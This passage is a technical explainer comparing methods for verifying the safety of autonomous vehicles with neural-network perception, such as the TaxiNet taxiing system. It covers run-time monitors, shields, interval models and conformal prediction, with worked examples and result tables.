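The guarantee also depends on the system being able to stop safely. In her talk on the two methods, Păsăreanu described a "safe fail state" that the system enters when the sequence breaks the assumption, and acknowledged that the monitor keeps the system safe by preventing it from operating. The stop is instantaneous in the model, but a real aircraft on the right-hand side, pointing right, keeps rolling towards the edge while it brakes. The model doesn't include speed, so it can't be used to calculate how far the aircraft rolls. If the fail-safe is a pilot, the pilot has to take over when the next wrong command would cause an accident.

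The monitor could also replace a dangerous command with a safe one, since every row of the table has at least one. Researchers call this shielding. It becomes much harder when the position is uncertain.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) change the estimate instead. They start from perception contracts, which cannot serve as run-time monitors because the actual state is unknown. They therefore invert the contract, using a second network to predict a set of actual states that could have produced each estimate. The controller acts as if the most dangerous of these states were the actual one.

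They tested this in a driving simulator with 54 combinations of road, weather and controller, most of them in fog and rain. Without correction, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in 45 of them. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average. In the other 12, the actual state had fallen outside the predicted set. The safety proof requires the set to contain the actual state every time, but on test data it did so 91.2% of the time. The method lets the car keep driving, but its guarantee again depends on how well the training data cover the conditions on the road.

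## When light changes and data are scarce

The accident probabilities computed from TaxiNet's error rates depend on strong assumptions about the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the network's input images must come from a distribution that stays fixed over time, and that Boeing's 11,108 images must be independent draws from it. They call relaxing these conditions challenging but important. Their Markov chain also relies on a condition they do not list, that the new estimate drawn at each step depends only on the aircraft's actual state. In the model, misreading one image therefore never makes the network more likely to misread the next.

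How often the run-time guard stops the aircraft depends heavily on whether its rejections are independent. In the published code, the system aborts after ten rejected images in a row. The guard rejects 17.9% of images, so if rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that a tenth of taxiing takes place in the dark, and that the guard rejects 90% of images there and 10% elsewhere. It still rejects 18% overall, but the probability of ten rejections in a row is now about 3.5%, roughly a million times higher. Wrong estimates that get past the guard can cluster in the same way, and it usually takes several close together to push the aircraft off the taxiway.

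### Păsăreanu's replies

In her 2023 talk, Păsăreanu discussed several such objections. For adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a network, she suggested a robustness certifier as the guard. A certifier proves only that the network's answer is stable under small changes to the image, not that it is right, so an image that TaxiNet misreads by a wide margin would pass.

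Păsăreanu suggested using an out-of-distribution detector to catch images unlike anything in the data set. Such a detector might well flag an image as too dark, but the next image will be just as dark, so the aircraft will soon hand over to the pilot. Nobody can measure how often the detector misses unfamiliar images without first collecting some. Stratified sampling, which she suggested for rare events, has a similar weakness because it helps only with situations that somebody has thought of.

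Păsăreanu replied that if the data set is not representative, the system should be safe at least in the average case that the data describe. That is a sensible minimum requirement, but a system with an average accident risk of 1% could have no risk in daylight and a 10% risk in the dark, if it is dark a tenth of the time. She also proposed treating the error rates as unknowns and deriving them from the analysis of the closed loop. Developers could then have a target for the network, though they would still need representative images to check whether it meets the target. The weakest assumption needs no image data, which is why she presented it as covering distribution shift.

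### A separate table for each kind of light

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues, including Gopinath, Mangal and Păsăreanu, divided Boeing's images into a bright set and a dark set and built a separate probabilistic abstraction from each. TaxiNet gets the heading class right for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

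In the dark, TaxiNet also errs more in one direction. When the aircraft is on the line and pointing along it, TaxiNet classifies 499 of the dark images correctly and 621 as "centre, pointing left". For bright images, the same counts are 964 and 44. So the error that causes most of the unnecessary right turns occurs mainly in dark images. The new tables also count position and heading jointly, so the model no longer treats errors in the two as independent.

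A scenario is a fixed number of steps under one condition, here 20 steps in bright or dark light. The table gives the worst-case probability of an accident over two scenarios in a row. In the first column of figures, the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting in the centre, pointing straight. In the second, it has the same probability of starting in one of the three middle position classes, with any heading. The calculation assigns the remaining 10% to the starting states that make an accident most likely.

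| Light | Start: centre, straight | Start: near the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 |

The last row uses a single table for all images, as the 2023 analysis did. From the better start, its figure of 31% is ten times too high for bright light and little more than half the correct figure for darkness. The pooled model in effect picks the light conditions at random again at every step. The order of bright and dark stretches also matters, especially from the looser start, presumably because a bright first stretch gives the aircraft time to get back to the line before dark.

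### Any number of stretches, in any order

To combine scenarios cheaply, Watson and colleagues reduce each one to a summary (A, b). For every safe starting state, b contains the probability of an accident during the scenario, and A contains the probabilities of ending in each safe state without one. If x is the row of probabilities for the aircraft's starting state, the accident risk is x · b, and xA describes where the surviving runs end up. Two scenarios in sequence have the summary

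(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂),

because an accident happens either in the first scenario or, after surviving that, in the second.

The paper has a small example with two safe states. From state 1, the system has an accident with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6, and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, the corresponding probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the scenario happens twice, the accident risk starting from state 1 is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34, and starting from state 2 it is 0.21.

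Computing all the TaxiNet summaries took 80 seconds on a laptop, after which analyzing any sequence takes almost no additional time. PRISM took 482 seconds to analyze a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

Nobody knows in advance how often clouds will pass over the taxiway, so Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for unknown sequences. It needs a condition φ on the starting probabilities with two properties. Whenever φ holds, the accident risk in any one of the scenarios is at most ε, and φ holds again afterwards for the runs that survive. The accident risk over k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

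1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

In the small example, let φ require that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The risk in one scenario is then at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The paper gives 0.15, which is slightly too low. For two scenarios, the rule gives 1 − 0.83² = 0.311, and the exact worst case is 0.301.

To find φ for the aircraft, the researchers guess a value of ε and take all starting probabilities for which the risk is at most ε in both kinds of light. A solver checks whether the surviving runs always stay within that set. If they do not, the researchers try a higher ε.

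For bright and dark light together, ε = 0.306 works, and with k = 5 the bound is about 84%. This bound is sound but loose, because it uses the maximum risk for every stretch, even if all five are bright. For bright light alone, ε = 0.01 also works, which lowers the bound for five stretches to 4.9%. For two stretches in any light, the rule gives 52%. The table gives a higher figure, 55%, for two dark stretches because it also allows starting probabilities that violate φ.

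The same method works for conditions other than light. Watson and colleagues applied it to a simulated F1Tenth car, a one-tenth-scale model racing car that senses the track with a laser scanner. Each scenario is a track segment, and the car fails if it hits a wall or takes more than 30 steps. From a good starting position, its worst-case probability of failure is 0.338 over four left turns and 0.069 over four right turns, so it would do much better on a clockwise circuit. Data from three kinds of segment are enough to analyse any track made of them. The researchers warn that the absolute figures should be taken with "a grain of salt", because both case studies use highly simplified models.

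Within a scenario, the method still treats images as independent draws from a fixed distribution, and dusk has to count as either bright or dark. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes to future work. Splitting the data also leaves fewer images for each estimate. With 15 states and two kinds of light, the 11,108 images average about 370 for each combination of state and light, spread over 15 possible answers. Yet the method treats the resulting error rates as exact.

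### Acting on uncertain error rates

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses intervals instead of these exact rates to build a shield that blocks unsafe commands. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models a system that must choose its actions without seeing its actual state.

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. A new controller takes the aircraft to different places, which changes how often each state occurs but not the error rates within a state, so a table with one row per actual state is not affected. New weather or a new camera changes the error rates, and the intervals are meant to allow for those changes as far as possible. The intervals also keep unseen errors in the model. For the heading error that never appeared in Boeing's data, an ordinary 95% interval runs from zero to 0.18%.

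Such intervals protect well against a small sample but poorly against one taken in the wrong light, because their width depends on the number of images and not on how much conditions might change. Adding more bright images narrows the intervals, which leaves the error rates at night even further outside them.

The shield works with beliefs, each of which assigns a probability to every possible actual state, given the commands and estimates so far. After a command, the shield updates the belief using the dynamics. After an estimate, it multiplies each state's probability by the probability that the state would produce that estimate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Because the error rates are intervals, many beliefs are consistent with the same history. The exact set of these beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield keeps a simpler set that contains it, with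 a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability. It lets a command through only if the command is safe with probability at least β under every belief in that simpler set.

Suppose there are two states, and state 1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an estimate that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the least favourable case, the new probability of state 1 is

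0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and in the most favourable case it is 0.87. With β = 0.6, the shield blocks a command that is safe only in state 1. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 0.73 and allow it.

Scarbro and Mangal tested this on a 16-state version of the taxiing system, with a controller trained by trial and error. Each shield controlled 200 simulated runs of 20 steps, with true error rates chosen at random within the intervals. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every command. The table shows each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest accidents.

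| What the shield uses | Accident | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every belief in the set | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| A sample of 500 beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| One belief, from single error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| The latest estimate only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |

An accident in one run out of four is still a poor result. Scarbro and Mangal attribute it mainly to TaxiNet, since a shield cannot recover information that was missing from the network's estimates. The full set's advantage over a single belief is also not very stable. A further series used intervals of various widths and error rates chosen to cause as many accidents as possible. The best accident rates were 27% for the full set and 29.5% for the single belief, but the single belief completed far more runs safely (70% against 53.5%).

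If the true rates lie within the intervals, the full set guarantees that the system stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least (βγ)ᴴ. Here γ is the probability that a command considered safe for the actual state keeps the system safe for one more step, and it is 1 in these tests. For 20 steps and β = 0.95, the guaranteed probability is only 36%, while 66% of the simulated runs had no accident.

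Results on the other three test systems depended on how much an estimate reveals:

- In Obstacle, a grid with 50 states but only three possible estimates, the full set reduced accidents from 16% to 5.5% compared with a single belief, but 80.5% of its runs got stuck.
- In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the estimate nearly identifies the state. All the shields that could run had accident rates of 3% or less and never got stuck.
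- In Refuel, a grid with 344 states and a limited fuel supply, the single belief, at the setting chosen for the fewest accidents, avoided them all but got stuck in 84% of runs.

Computing the full set was infeasible for CartPole, which has 82 states, and for Refuel. Even for the taxiing system, computing it took 83 milliseconds per decision, nearly 9,000 times as long as updating a single belief. The sampled version ran on all four systems, but it can miss the worst belief and has no guarantee.

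### Checking a model in a new environment

Developers could also test whether a model still holds in a new environment before relying on it there. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues build a model with interval error rates in one environment and use a model checker to find the lowest probability of safe operation that the intervals allow. Then they collect labelled runs in a second environment. For each state, they start by treating all combinations of error rates as equally plausible, update these plausibilities with the new counts, and calculate the probability that the second environment's error rates lie within the original intervals.

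The resulting guarantee has two parts: a level of confidence that the model still holds, and a minimum probability that the system is safe if it does. Wider intervals fit more environments but lower that minimum probability. The model also accounts for every position within a grid cell, whereas the taxiing models of 2023 treat each cell as a single point.

In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. Four data sets from the original environment received confidences between 0.65 and 0.78. Ten shifted environments, in which the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs, all received zero. The separation is clean, but Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not be certain whether those belonged inside or outside the model. A gradual change in the light would probably be hard to classify for the same reason.

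The scores are also medians over all states, which the researchers chose because states with few data would otherwise lower the score. However, the guarantee requires the whole model to hold. If the confidence is 0.78 for each of 20 states, the probability that the model holds for all of them is less than 1%. The median is useful as a warning, but it does not provide the confidence the theorem requires.

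### Errors that persist from one image to the next

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives error bounds from past errors, can handle a shadow that stays in view. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) treats each whole run as one data point. The basic idea is to record the largest perception error in each of, say, 1,500 runs and sort these values. The largest error in a new run from the same distribution then has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding the 1,426th smallest value. A shadow that spoils ten images in a row counts only once, through the largest error it causes, so errors within a run can be correlated in any way. A verification tool then computes every state the vehicle could reach if its errors stay within the bound.

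If the network is inaccurate in only a few places, a single error bound for the whole run is too loose everywhere else. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions with separate bounds and split the permitted 5% failure probability among them. They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated car that must swing back and forth to climb a hill, with a camera network and blurred images. With seven regions, the computed sets of reachable positions were about a fifth smaller in total than those from the best competing method, which sets a separate bound for each time step. On 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2% of the time. The verification took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the competing method.

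The network was not trained on blurred images, but the researchers calculated the bounds from blurred runs, so the guarantee holds only for the kind of blur in those runs. It also applies only to the controller that produced them. The method needs complete runs with TaxiNet in control, so Boeing's separate labelled images would not be enough.

All four methods require a model of the dynamics and labelled data from the conditions of operation. They differ in what they assume about the errors:

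| Method | Assumption removed | Assumption kept |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | The light stays the same | Known conditions, with independent images and exact error rates in each |
| Scarbro and Mangal | The measured rates are exact and the same at every step | The true rates always lie within the intervals |
| Peper and colleagues | The new environment matches the old one | Independent runs from the new environment, which then stays the same |
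| Geng and colleagues | Errors within a run are independent | Independent runs from one fixed distribution, with the same controller |
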